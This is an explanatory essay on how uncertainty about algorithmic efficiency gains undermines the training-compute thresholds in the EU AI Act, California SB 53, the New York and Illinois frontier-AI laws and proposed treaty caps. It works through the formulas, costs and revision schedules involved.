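# How uncertainty about algorithmic progress affects AI policy based on training compute

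## What do compute rules measure, and what is algorithmic progress?

Several governments decide which AI models need close attention partly by how much computation was used to train them. The threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations in the European Union and 10^26 in California, New York and Illinois, and a developer whose model crosses it takes on legal duties. These rules use computation because models have tended to become more capable as developers trained them with more of it. But developers also keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, so a threshold that covers every worrying model this year may miss some next year. How soon that happens depends on how fast the computation needed for a given capability falls, which nobody has measured well. The best guess in an essay from the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, is that it falls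 about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for fractions. Training compute is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. In a week at that speed, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A developer would need about 10,000 of these chips running at that speed for a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, and longer in practice, because chips run well below their rated speed during training.

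Nobody has to watch the chips to get a figure, though. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, making a prediction costs about 2 FLOP per parameter (one multiplication and one addition). Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about 4 more. With N parameters and D tokens, training compute C is therefore roughly

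C ≈ 6ND.

By the formula, training a small model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about four and a half days on that one A100 at full speed. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes just over 10^26 FLOP. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, N counts only the parameters in use. A developer chooses N and D before training starts and so knows C in advance. Outsiders often have to guess C, since many companies publish neither N nor D.

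The formula describes pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Researchers evaluate this stage by pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In post-training, the developer then fine-tunes the model on chosen examples or uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. When Heim and Koessler wrote, fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much compute as pretraining, yet post-training could improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. They advised regulators not to count post-training compute because it was small, hard to track across many rounds of fine-tuning, and untested by research on scaling.

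Lawmakers mostly ignored that advice, and they seem to have been right. Leading developers now rely heavily on post-training to produce models that reason at length before answering. Epoch AI points out that developers publish too little about how much compute this takes for anyone to work out a trend. A rule that counted only pretraining would leave out a growing and unknown share of the total.

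The evidence linking training compute to danger starts with scaling laws, the measured relationships between compute and loss. As compute increases, loss falls along a fairly smooth curve, and models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks. Developers have acted on this for more than a decade, and Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about 4-fold a year since 2010. But scaling laws only relate compute to loss. A second step is needed to predict a particular skill from loss, such as finding security holes in software, and a third to predict actual harm from that skill, since harm depends on who uses the model and what defences they meet. Heim and Koessler support compute thresholds but still call compute "a crude proxy for model capabilities and an even cruder proxy for risks".

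### The same capability for less

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a fixed capability. It can come from better algorithms, such as a new model architecture, or from better data, such as training text with the junk filtered out. Some researchers prefer the term "software progress" because "algorithmic" leaves out data, which may account for most of the gain.

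Epoch AI explains algorithmic progress with a graph that has training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis. Each training method has a line showing the capability it reaches at each level of compute. A better method shifts the line to the left. The horizontal gap between the old and new lines shows how much less compute is needed to reach the same capability, and the vertical gap shows how much more capability the same compute produces.

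The horizontal reading gives the number that matters most for thresholds, the annual efficiency factor, g. If g is 3, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today needs a third of that in a year and a ninth in two years. The vertical reading leads to effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference date:

effective compute = C × g^t,

where t is the number of years since that date. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP two years after the reference date, and g has been 3 throughout. The effective compute is nine times larger, 1.8 × 10^26. In other words, the model should be about as good as one that would have needed 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP with the older methods. A legal threshold of 10^26 does not apply to it, because statutes count C, while what a model can do follows effective compute more closely.

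DistilBERT, a language model that Hugging Face released in 2019, is an early example of how large the saving in compute can be. It kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, which Google had released the year before, and, by Epoch AI's figures, took 3% of the compute. However, Hugging Face trained it on BERT's outputs, a technique known as distillation, so BERT had to be trained first. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models.

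DistilBERT is a clear example of catch-up progress, a fall in the compute needed to match an existing capability. Frontier progress consists of efficiency gains that let the leading developers reach capabilities no model had before. One discovery can contribute to both, but not necessarily equally. Some improvements are scale-dependent innovations, meaning that the saving changes with the amount of compute, usually growing as compute grows. Such an innovation may help a company with a giant data centre a great deal and a university lab very little.

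Catch-up progress determines when a capability that already worries regulators can be reached with less training compute than a rule's threshold. Frontier progress does not create this gap, because it improves the models trained with the most compute, which the rule still covers. But those models gain ability faster than their FLOP counts suggest, so the requirements that apply above the threshold may be too light for them.

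### Why governments chose compute

Training compute is a crude measure, but it is popular largely because governments can use it before a model exists. A government cannot test a model that has not been trained, but it can ask a developer how large a training run it is planning. Of the alternatives Heim and Koessler examine, risk estimates and capability evaluations track danger better than compute does, but neither is available early and cheaply enough to serve as a first screen.

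Training compute also depends on physical hardware. Training at 10^26 FLOP takes thousands of specialised chips, which a developer must either buy or rent from a cloud company. If the developer rents them, the cloud company can confirm how much compute it used without seeing the model, its code or its data. This gives a regulator an independent source, which it would not have for, say, a company's private assessment of its model's hacking ability.

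A single number is also convenient. A firm's lawyers can tell whether the rule applies. Training compute tracks spending, so small firms and academic groups mostly fall outside the rule without a written exemption. The threshold is hard to evade, because a developer who trains with less compute to stay below it will normally end up with a worse model.

Algorithmic progress weakens that last argument. Heim and Koessler acknowledge the problem but answer that efficiency gains are incremental improvements in technique, not active attempts by a developer to dodge the rule. That is a fair point about intent, but whether it reassures a regulator depends on the rate of progress. If efficiency improves by a factor of 1.5 a year, the erosion is slow enough to manage with occasional revisions. At a factor of 10 a year, the gains are hard to call incremental. The computer scientist Sara Hooker had already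 warned in 2024 that such thresholds might quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that her critique misjudged the thresholds' purpose. They argue that compute only has to be good enough for regulators to decide where to look first, and that regulators can then use better measures.

### The laws and their lines

The first prominent rule of this type was President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023. It required companies to notify the US government when they were developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, to report how they protected the model's weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could use to run the model), and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 10^26 threshold remained in use.

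The EU's AI Act sets the lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model and its hardware secure. Under the text adopted in 2024, a provider can argue that a model above the threshold poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including how many people use it.

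California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, adopted the American figure. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The statute does not mention compute used to generate synthetic training data, or to train a larger model whose outputs the developer used for training. These omissions matter because distillation and synthetic data are two of the main ways to get more capability from a smaller run. An explanatory recital in the EU Act does list synthetic data generation.

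SB 53 has two tiers of duties. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report when it releases one, and must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its own models internally. The revenue test spares smaller firms these heavier duties, but it does not extend the law to models below the compute threshold, however capable they are. A company with $50 billion in revenue would have no duties under the law for a highly capable model trained on 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

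New York and Illinois copied the structure. The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's compute definition almost word for word, along with the $500 million test. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office inside the Department of Financial Services. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same compute threshold and $500 million test, and adds a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*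 (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the alignment of these three large states as a de facto national standard. If so, an error in the compute threshold would affect regulation across the United States.

| Law | Compute line | Start of duties | Who can change the line | Scheduled review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | August 2025 for general-purpose models | European Commission, by delegated act | None fixed; when necessary |
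| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | January 2026 | State legislature | Yearly recommendations, first due 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | January 2027 | State legislature | Yearly report from 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | State legislature | Yearly report from 1 January 2029 |

The two right-hand columns of the table show how the law can respond to algorithmic progress. The EU has the quicker procedure on paper. Article 51 of the Act, as adopted, directs the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements as an example. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which it writes itself and which the European Parliament or the Council can block. But the EU has no fixed schedule that would require the Commission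 to consider whether an amendment is needed.

California has a fixed review schedule but a slower procedure for making changes. Its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first deadline is 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's official listing, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The legislature has to adopt any change, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General revise the definition by regulation, but legislators removed that power, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. People who distrust open-ended agency authority will agree with that decision. It also means that a correction requires a report, a bill, votes in both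 houses and the governor's signature, while the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling.

The requirements in New York and Illinois are looser still. Each state requires a yearly report that includes recommended updates to the law, "if any", but neither singles out the compute definition. New York's office can also write rules to implement the Act and consider extra reporting requirements, but the clause granting these powers doesn't expressly let it change the 10^26 threshold.

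In SB 53's findings, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may then be needed. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that efficiency gains could put more capable and riskier models under the law's threshold of 10^26 operations, and says the threshold already misses DeepSeek's models. It interprets the law's yearly review as a response to this problem.

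However, the review may keep a definition based largely on compute. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider whether a developer can know before training that the law will cover it, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Heim and Koessler list nearly the same advantages for training compute. A definition based on capability tests would make it hard for developers to know before training whether they will be covered. The department must also take account of federal thresholds and align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes, so Congress could end up changing California's definition. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan released an updated FRONTIER ACT in November 2026 that would set a federal floor for AI legislation.

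People who agree that the threshold should be revised may still disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Catch-up progress is a reason to lower it, because developers can reach dangerous capabilities with less compute. Heim and Koessler give reasons to raise it. Experience may show that models just above the threshold are harmless. Also, as compute gets cheaper, more small developers will cross a fixed threshold. They will face compliance costs they can hardly afford, and regulators will have more filings to review.

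### Filter, report, cap

Compute monitoring is a general term for policies that track chips, data centres or training runs to find or limit powerful AI development. These policies use the same measure of compute in three different ways, and the harm from misjudging the rate of algorithmic progress differs between them.

The mildest use of a compute threshold is as a filter. Regulators examine the models that cross it and decide what to do next based on what they find. Heim and Koessler think compute should be used this way. They would allow some precautionary measures at the threshold itself, provided that developers can drop them if later testing shows they were unnecessary. The EU's presumption comes close to this design. If the threshold misses a model, the Commission can still bring it under the rules by another route, provided it learns about the model.

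A reporting trigger requires a developer to provide information as soon as it crosses the compute threshold, whatever the model turns out to be like. The three state laws work mainly in this way, as the 2023 executive order did. Their purpose is to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy, which is how *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53. If the threshold misses a model it should have covered, the state never receives the report that might have shown the threshold was in the wrong place. SB 53 encourages but does not require frontier developers to report serious incidents involving their smaller models, and a company that has never crossed 10^26 operations has no reporting duty.

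The third use is a hard cap, a ban on training above some amount of compute. None of the laws in the table contains one. Hard caps appear in proposals for international agreements, where the parties would not trust each other's paperwork and would want to monitor the hardware. A cluster of chips cannot perform more operations than the number of chips, times their speed, times the hours they run. A thousand A100s running at full speed for a year produce at most about 10^25 FLOP. An inspector who knows where the large clusters are can therefore put a ceiling on what anyone could have trained in them, without relying on what the owners report about parameters and tokens. Executive Order 14110 used a similar idea for reporting. Besides its reporting threshold for models, it had one for clusters, set at 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size at full speed would reach 10^26 operations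 in under twelve days.

Counting chips does not show whether a large training run took place, because the same cluster can train a model or run finished ones for customers. Algorithmic progress creates a more basic problem for inspectors. If a forbidden capability comes to need a tenth of the compute, they have to find and watch clusters a tenth of the size, which are far more numerous, more widely spread and less conspicuous in their power use. Missing a model is worse under a cap than under a filter, where the model only goes unexamined for a while, because what the cap was agreed to prevent has already happened.

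A cap can limit an activity directly instead of limiting the compute that goes into it. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Such a cap would be harder to verify, and ease of verification is the main attraction of compute. An inspector can count chips from outside a building but would have to go inside to learn what the models there are working on.

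## How much does the rate of progress matter to a compute threshold?

Suppose that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is the first that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. A regulator who wants to catch every later model with this skill has to know how much compute the skill will take next year, and the year after. If training becomes more efficient by the factor g each year, then after t years the skill takes

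C(t) = C0 / g^t,

where C0 is the compute it took at first, here 10^26 FLOP. At g = 2 the requirement halves every year and reaches 1.25 × 10^25 after three years. At g = 50 it falls over the same three years to 8 × 10^20, which is more than 15,000 times lower. The table shows four rates. Three are the bottom, the best guess and the top of Epoch AI's range. The other is the 3-fold rate that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

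| g | FLOP needed after 1 year | FLOP needed after 3 years | A100 chips that could supply the 3-year figure in 30 days | Time until a fixed line is ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 15,000 | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4,600 | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 10^25 | 10^23 | 120 | 1 year |
| 50 | 2 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^20 | 1 | 7 months |

The chip counts assume that every A100 runs at its full rated speed, so a real training run would need more of them. Even so, the hardware ranges from a large data centre in the top row to a single card in an office in the bottom row.

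Taking logarithms shows why the rows move apart so quickly:

log C(t) = log C0 − t log g.

On a logarithmic scale, the requirement falls along a straight line whose slope depends on g, and the gap between two lines with different slopes grows in proportion to time. If a regulator knows only that g lies between 2 and 50, the highest and lowest estimates of the requirement differ by a factor of 25 after one year, 625 after two and 15,625 after three, or about 1.4 orders of magnitude a year. Uncertainty about the starting point C0 does not grow over time. If the regulator knows C0 only to within a tenfold range, uncertainty about g becomes the larger of the two after about nine months. If better measurement narrowed the range for g to between 3 and 10, the estimates after three years would differ by a factor of 37.

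The formula assumes that g is the same at every scale of training, so a better method moves the whole line on Epoch AI's graph without changing its slope. If large runs gain more from better methods than small ones do, a rate measured on large models will be too fast for small ones. This matters most in the bottom row of the table, where the compute needed for the capability falls by five orders of magnitude. A single rate is unlikely to hold over that range, so the figure of 8 × 10^20 follows from the formula but is a poor forecast.

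The formula also assumes that g is the same every year, but progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to around two years of progress at the 3-fold rate. They worry that a regulator might get little warning of a jump, whereas a steady 3-fold decline each year would give plenty of signs that a threshold was failing.

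### How often the line has to move

In the example, a line at 10^26 starts to miss the capability as soon as efficiency improves at all. A regulator therefore has to decide how large a miss to tolerate. If the line may sit at most k times above the compute that the capability really takes, the regulator has to revise it every

t = log k / log g

years. With k = 10 this gives the intervals in the last column of the table. The same formula tells a regulator how long a safety margin lasts. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could set a threshold an order of magnitude or so lower to allow for future improvements in post-training. Ordinary algorithmic progress would use up a tenfold margin in 3.3 years at g = 2 and in seven months at g = 50.

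California's yearly review is frequent enough at the slower rates, since the threshold drifts only two- or threefold between recommendations. At g = 10 it drifts tenfold, and if the bill that follows takes another year to pass, the threshold is a hundred times too high by the time it is corrected. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and have the parties review that figure at least once a year, because dangerous systems will take less compute over time. Heim and Koessler wanted the US government to check the thresholds in the 2023 executive order at least every couple of months. Of these schedules, only theirs would keep the drift below a factor of two at g = 50.

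Scher and colleagues would also let the head of their treaty's technical body lower a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's executive council, at first just the United States and China, approved it. The technical body could therefore respond to a jump in efficiency within days, but either government could restore the old threshold a month later by withholding approval.

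Both treaty drafts ban training above 10^24 FLOP, although they were written two years apart. If that was the right threshold for the methods of late 2023, the equivalent in late 2025 was about 10^23 FLOP at g = 3 and 10^22 at g = 10, the level at which Scher and colleagues only begin to monitor training. Neither draft bases its threshold on a measurement of where danger begins. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because, they write, nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities.

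A legislature could avoid repeated votes by writing a schedule for lowering the threshold into the law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act has no automatic adjustment formula. Such a formula needs a value for g. If the law assumes g is 10 and it is actually 50, the threshold will be 125 times too high after three years, which is far better than the 125,000-fold error of a fixed threshold. But a schedule can also do worse than a fixed threshold. If g is actually 2, the schedule will put the threshold 125 times too low after three years, while a fixed one would be only 8 times too high.

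### When a small developer can afford it

Thresholds count operations, but developers pay in dollars. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the path from money to performance in two steps. An investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) operations at current hardware prices, and current training methods, f_a, turn those operations into performance p:

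p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both steps improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders can reach levels no one has reached before. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better hardware and methods together cut the cost nearly fourfold a year.

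Pilz and colleagues follow a single capability through three kinds of developer. A company that spends heavily to advance the frontier gets it first, then a firm with a moderate budget, and eventually an individual. By then, the improvements that let the individual train such a model have taken the large company well beyond that capability. This simple version assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets each improvement at the same time and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax all three assumptions. Leading companies raise their budgets faster than others and keep many methods secret, which widens their lead. If a company publishes a model's weights, or a thief steals them, other people get the capability without training a model.

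The network-intrusion example can be priced using Heim and Koessler's estimate that a 10^26 FLOP run costs about $70 million. They assume an optimistic rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 and leave out staff and experiments, so the real cost would be higher. Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys, averaged over all AI chips sold, has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If rental prices follow the average, the cost of the capability falls by a factor of 1.49 × g each year.

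| g | Cost of the run after 3 years | Wait until $1 million is enough | Wait if the $1 million budget doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.6 million | 3.9 years | 2.4 years |
| 3 | $780,000 | 2.8 years | 1.9 years |
| 10 | $21,000 | 1.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50 | $170 | 1 year | 10 months |

Without algorithmic progress, cheaper chips would take more than ten years to bring the cost of a $70 million run down to $1 million. Even at g = 2, algorithmic progress accounts for most of the fall in cost. A growing budget shortens the wait for an affordable run most when g is low, because at high g the price falls so fast that the budget hardly matters.

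The largest developers are also using more compute each year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), spending on frontier training runs has been rising 3.5-fold a year, and the compute in those runs 5-fold. A small developer with a constant budget gets only 1.49 times as much compute each year, so the leaders' compute advantage over it grows 3.4-fold a year, or about 38-fold in three years. This growth does not depend on g. If everyone has the same methods, faster algorithmic progress brings a particular capability to small developers sooner but leaves them just as far behind in compute.

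Whether this lead protects anyone depends on the capability. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their better models for defence, such as by finding and fixing security holes before attackers with weaker models exploit them. For the network-intrusion skill, then, the waits in the table are roughly how long defenders have to prepare. A lead may help much less in biology, where people with a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one. A lead also shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling, because the leaders have little left to gain while everyone else catches up.

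### A line too high and a line too low

If the threshold is too high, a developer can train a dangerous model without any of the duties that apply above it. If it is too low, developers of harmless models pay for evaluations and paperwork, and the regulator has to find the few models that matter among many more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates how fast the number of models above a fixed threshold will grow. It projects the total compute that developers will use for AI and divides it between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In April 2025 there were about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and 2 above 10^26. The paper's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (90% interval 45 to 148). A threshold that covered only models within a factor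 of ten of the largest training run so far would add a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

Those counts assume fixed thresholds, and they are probably too low because the underlying database includes only notable models. Over time, a capability that was alarming in the first year comes to require less compute than a fixed threshold, while the threshold covers more and more models, most of them no longer near the frontier. Lowering the threshold to keep covering that capability would bring in even more models.

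The costs in the second table show whom a regulator would have to cover if it kept lowering the threshold to capture the example capability. After three years at g = 2, the threshold would cover training runs costing $2.6 million or more, whose developers can probably afford a compliance officer. At g = 10, it would cover runs costing $21,000, including those of university groups and small start-ups. At g = 50, it would cover hobbyists. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for leaving consumer-scale hardware out of compute governance altogether, to protect privacy and limit the concentration of power. If g is near the top of the range, a government that accepts this argument cannot keep lowering the threshold for long.

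Wrongly including a model is easier to correct than missing one. Under the EU's rules, a provider whose model is included by mistake can show that it poses no systemic risk, whereas a regulator who has missed a model may learn of it only after it does damage. This favors setting the threshold below the best guess, but a threshold that allows for fast progress can be far too low if progress is slow. To still catch the example capability in two years if g is 50, the threshold has to be 4 × 10^22 FLOP. If g turns out to be 2, that threshold is 625 times too low.

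Heim and Koessler argue that the rate of algorithmic progress is only an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall, because the threshold is meant to track risk and a society that improves its defences can tolerate more capable models. This is right for a skill like network intrusion if defenders use their time well. But "upper limit" is too strong, since Heim and Koessler also allow that malicious actors may become more numerous and that models may help attackers more than defenders. In those cases the threshold would have to fall faster than 1/g.

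Their argument is stronger for hardware. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission must consider "increased hardware efficiency" as well as algorithmic improvements when it updates the threshold. Cheaper chips allow more developers to afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, but they don't change what such a model can do.

### Why a cap depends on g more than a filter does

A regulator who uses compute as a filter mostly wants to see new capabilities when they first appear. Because of the performance effect, they are likely to appear first in the largest training runs, which stay above the threshold at any of the four rates. The rate g determines how long the regulator has between examining the first model with a capability and the time when many models below the threshold have it too. For the example capability and a developer with $1 million, that is almost four years at g = 2 and one year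 at g = 50. A regulator who underestimates g will prepare late, but will still know which capability to prepare for.

A reporting rule works much the same way for new capabilities. It is more vulnerable for old ones, because the regulator has no other source of information about developers below the threshold. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) concedes that comprehensive monitoring of training may not matter much to regimes based on legal liability or on companies reporting their own safety results. Such regimes accept a lower level of assurance from the start.

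A cap has to stop every training run that would produce the forbidden capability, including runs by small developers and by people hiding their work. Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, cites estimates of g from 3 to 60 and warns that dangerous runs will eventually fit on small, unmonitored clusters. Missing a run is also much harder to correct, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and Barnett argues that no developer can currently prove to a rival state that it has deleted every copy.

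Scher and colleagues would require monitoring for any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, 16 H100s take about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so using an unmonitored cluster to break the ban would be very slow. In one year they can perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The network-intrusion capability initially requires 10^26 FLOP, and this requirement falls to what the 16 chips can perform in a year after 7.6 years at g = 2, 4.8 years at g = 3, 2.3 years at g = 10 and 1.4 years at g = 50.

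To keep the same level of assurance, inspectors would have to shrink the permitted cluster by a factor of g every year. The limit would reach a single H100 in four years at g = 2, two and a half years at g = 3, and 14 months at g = 10. After that, inspectors would be looking for individual chips and eventually for ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Barnett's end point is when one consumer graphics card can train a given capability, by which time compute-based governance has probably become infeasible.

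For this reason both proposals try to lower g itself by restricting research that makes training more efficient. A cap on training alone would not do this. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that only very tight compute caps would dramatically slow the development of new algorithms. Barnett thinks that governments would need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. These would be far more intrusive than counting chips, since inspectors would have to interview researchers about their work. A government that believed g was 2 might reasonably delay the restrictions for a few years, but one that believed g was 10 or more would need them almost as soon as the cap took effect.

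Better verification technology may come too late to help at the faster rates of progress. Ansari reports an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and 4 years to develop chips that securely meter their own computation, and another 4 years to deploy them widely enough. Even in the shortest case, five and a half years, the example capability would need only about 3 × 10^20 FLOP at g = 10, which one A100 at full speed performs in under two weeks. At g = 2 it would need about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which still requires a sizeable cluster.

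## What do statistical models say about the rate?

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet set a record for recognising objects in photographs. Eight years later Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, worked out how much compute the same result took with newer methods. They retrained 15 popular open-source image models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold, a halving every 16 months. A halving time of T months corresponds to an annual factor of

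g = 2^(12/T),

so 16 months gives g = 1.7.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) showed in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that this figure depends heavily on using AlexNet's accuracy as the target. If the target is easy, researchers could have reached it with an early model by adding some compute, so better methods seem to save little. No realistic amount of compute would have brought an early model to a hard target, so in that case better methods seem to account for all the progress. They calculated that the choice of target could change the estimated pace about tenfold.

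Erdil and Besiroglu therefore fitted one equation to more than a hundred published image models of all levels of accuracy, without setting a target. The equation predicts a model's accuracy from its training compute, number of training images and year of publication. Any improvement associated with publication year, after adjusting for compute and images, counts as algorithmic progress. They found a halving time of 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. This gives an annual g of 2.5, with an interval of 1.4 to 8.

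### From perplexity to a halving time

The compute laws are aimed mainly at language models, and the best-known estimate for those comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They measured performance by perplexity, which equals e^L, where L is the pretraining loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among. Researchers have reported perplexity on the same few collections of text for many years, so old and new models are comparable. Ho and colleagues gathered results on three of these collections for over 400 models from about 200 papers, and tested 25 models themselves. The method needs each model's loss, date, number of parameters N and training dataset size D, which they had for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They then kept at most three models per paper, which removed about 50.

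They started from a scaling law that researchers at DeepMind had fitted in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that remains no matter how large the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little data. The exponents α and β determine how fast these two errors shrink as N and D grow.

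Algorithmic progress enters as a bonus that grows with time. After t years of progress, a model with N parameters and D tokens performs as if it had

N_eff = N × e^(r_N t) and D_eff = D × e^(r_D t),

where r_N and r_D are the yearly growth rates of the two bonuses. Putting N_eff and D_eff into the scaling law gives an equation that Ho and colleagues could fit to their data. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates:

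ln g = r_N + r_D, and the halving time is ln 2 / (r_N + r_D) years.

The fitted exponents were α = 0.068 and β = 0.040. With N and D held constant, the parameter error shrank by 0.4% a year and the data error by 3.6%. Dividing each yearly rate by its exponent gives r_N = 0.004/0.068 = 0.06 and r_D = 0.036/0.040 = 0.90. These sum to 0.96, so g is 2.6 and the halving time is 8.7 months. Refitting the equation to many resampled versions of the data gave a median halving time of 8.4 months.

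Models of this kind estimate total progress much better than they identify its sources. The estimates above attribute nearly all the progress to getting more out of each token, but neither yearly rate is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. When one comes out high the other comes out low, and only their sum is reasonably stable. Epoch AI adds that small changes to the fitting procedure can move most of the gain from data to parameters. In image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu found gains in the use of compute and no discernible gain in the use of data.

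The estimated total changes little under most changes to the equation. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants and scored each by fitting it to all the models but one, then predicting the result for the one left out. Their preferred variant accounted for 91% of the variation in the left-out results. It omits E, which they could not estimate precisely from the data, but putting E back only changed the halving time to 8.8 months.

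The definition of D mattered much more. Some developers train on the same text several times, so D can mean either the size of the dataset or the number of tokens processed in training, including repeats. Counting repeats and dropping about 90 models with no published number of passes shortened the halving time to 3.5 months, or g = 11. Counting repeats but assuming a single pass for those models gave 9.1 months, or g = 2.5. The treatment of these mostly obscure models can therefore move the central estimate from the slow part of the debated range to the fast part.

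### One paper, two intervals

Both versions of the paper give a halving time of about 8 months, but with different intervals. The first version, from March 2024, gives an interval of about 5 to 14 months. The version that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference that December gives about 2 to 22 months. As annual factors, the interval widened from 1.8–5.3 to 1.5–64.

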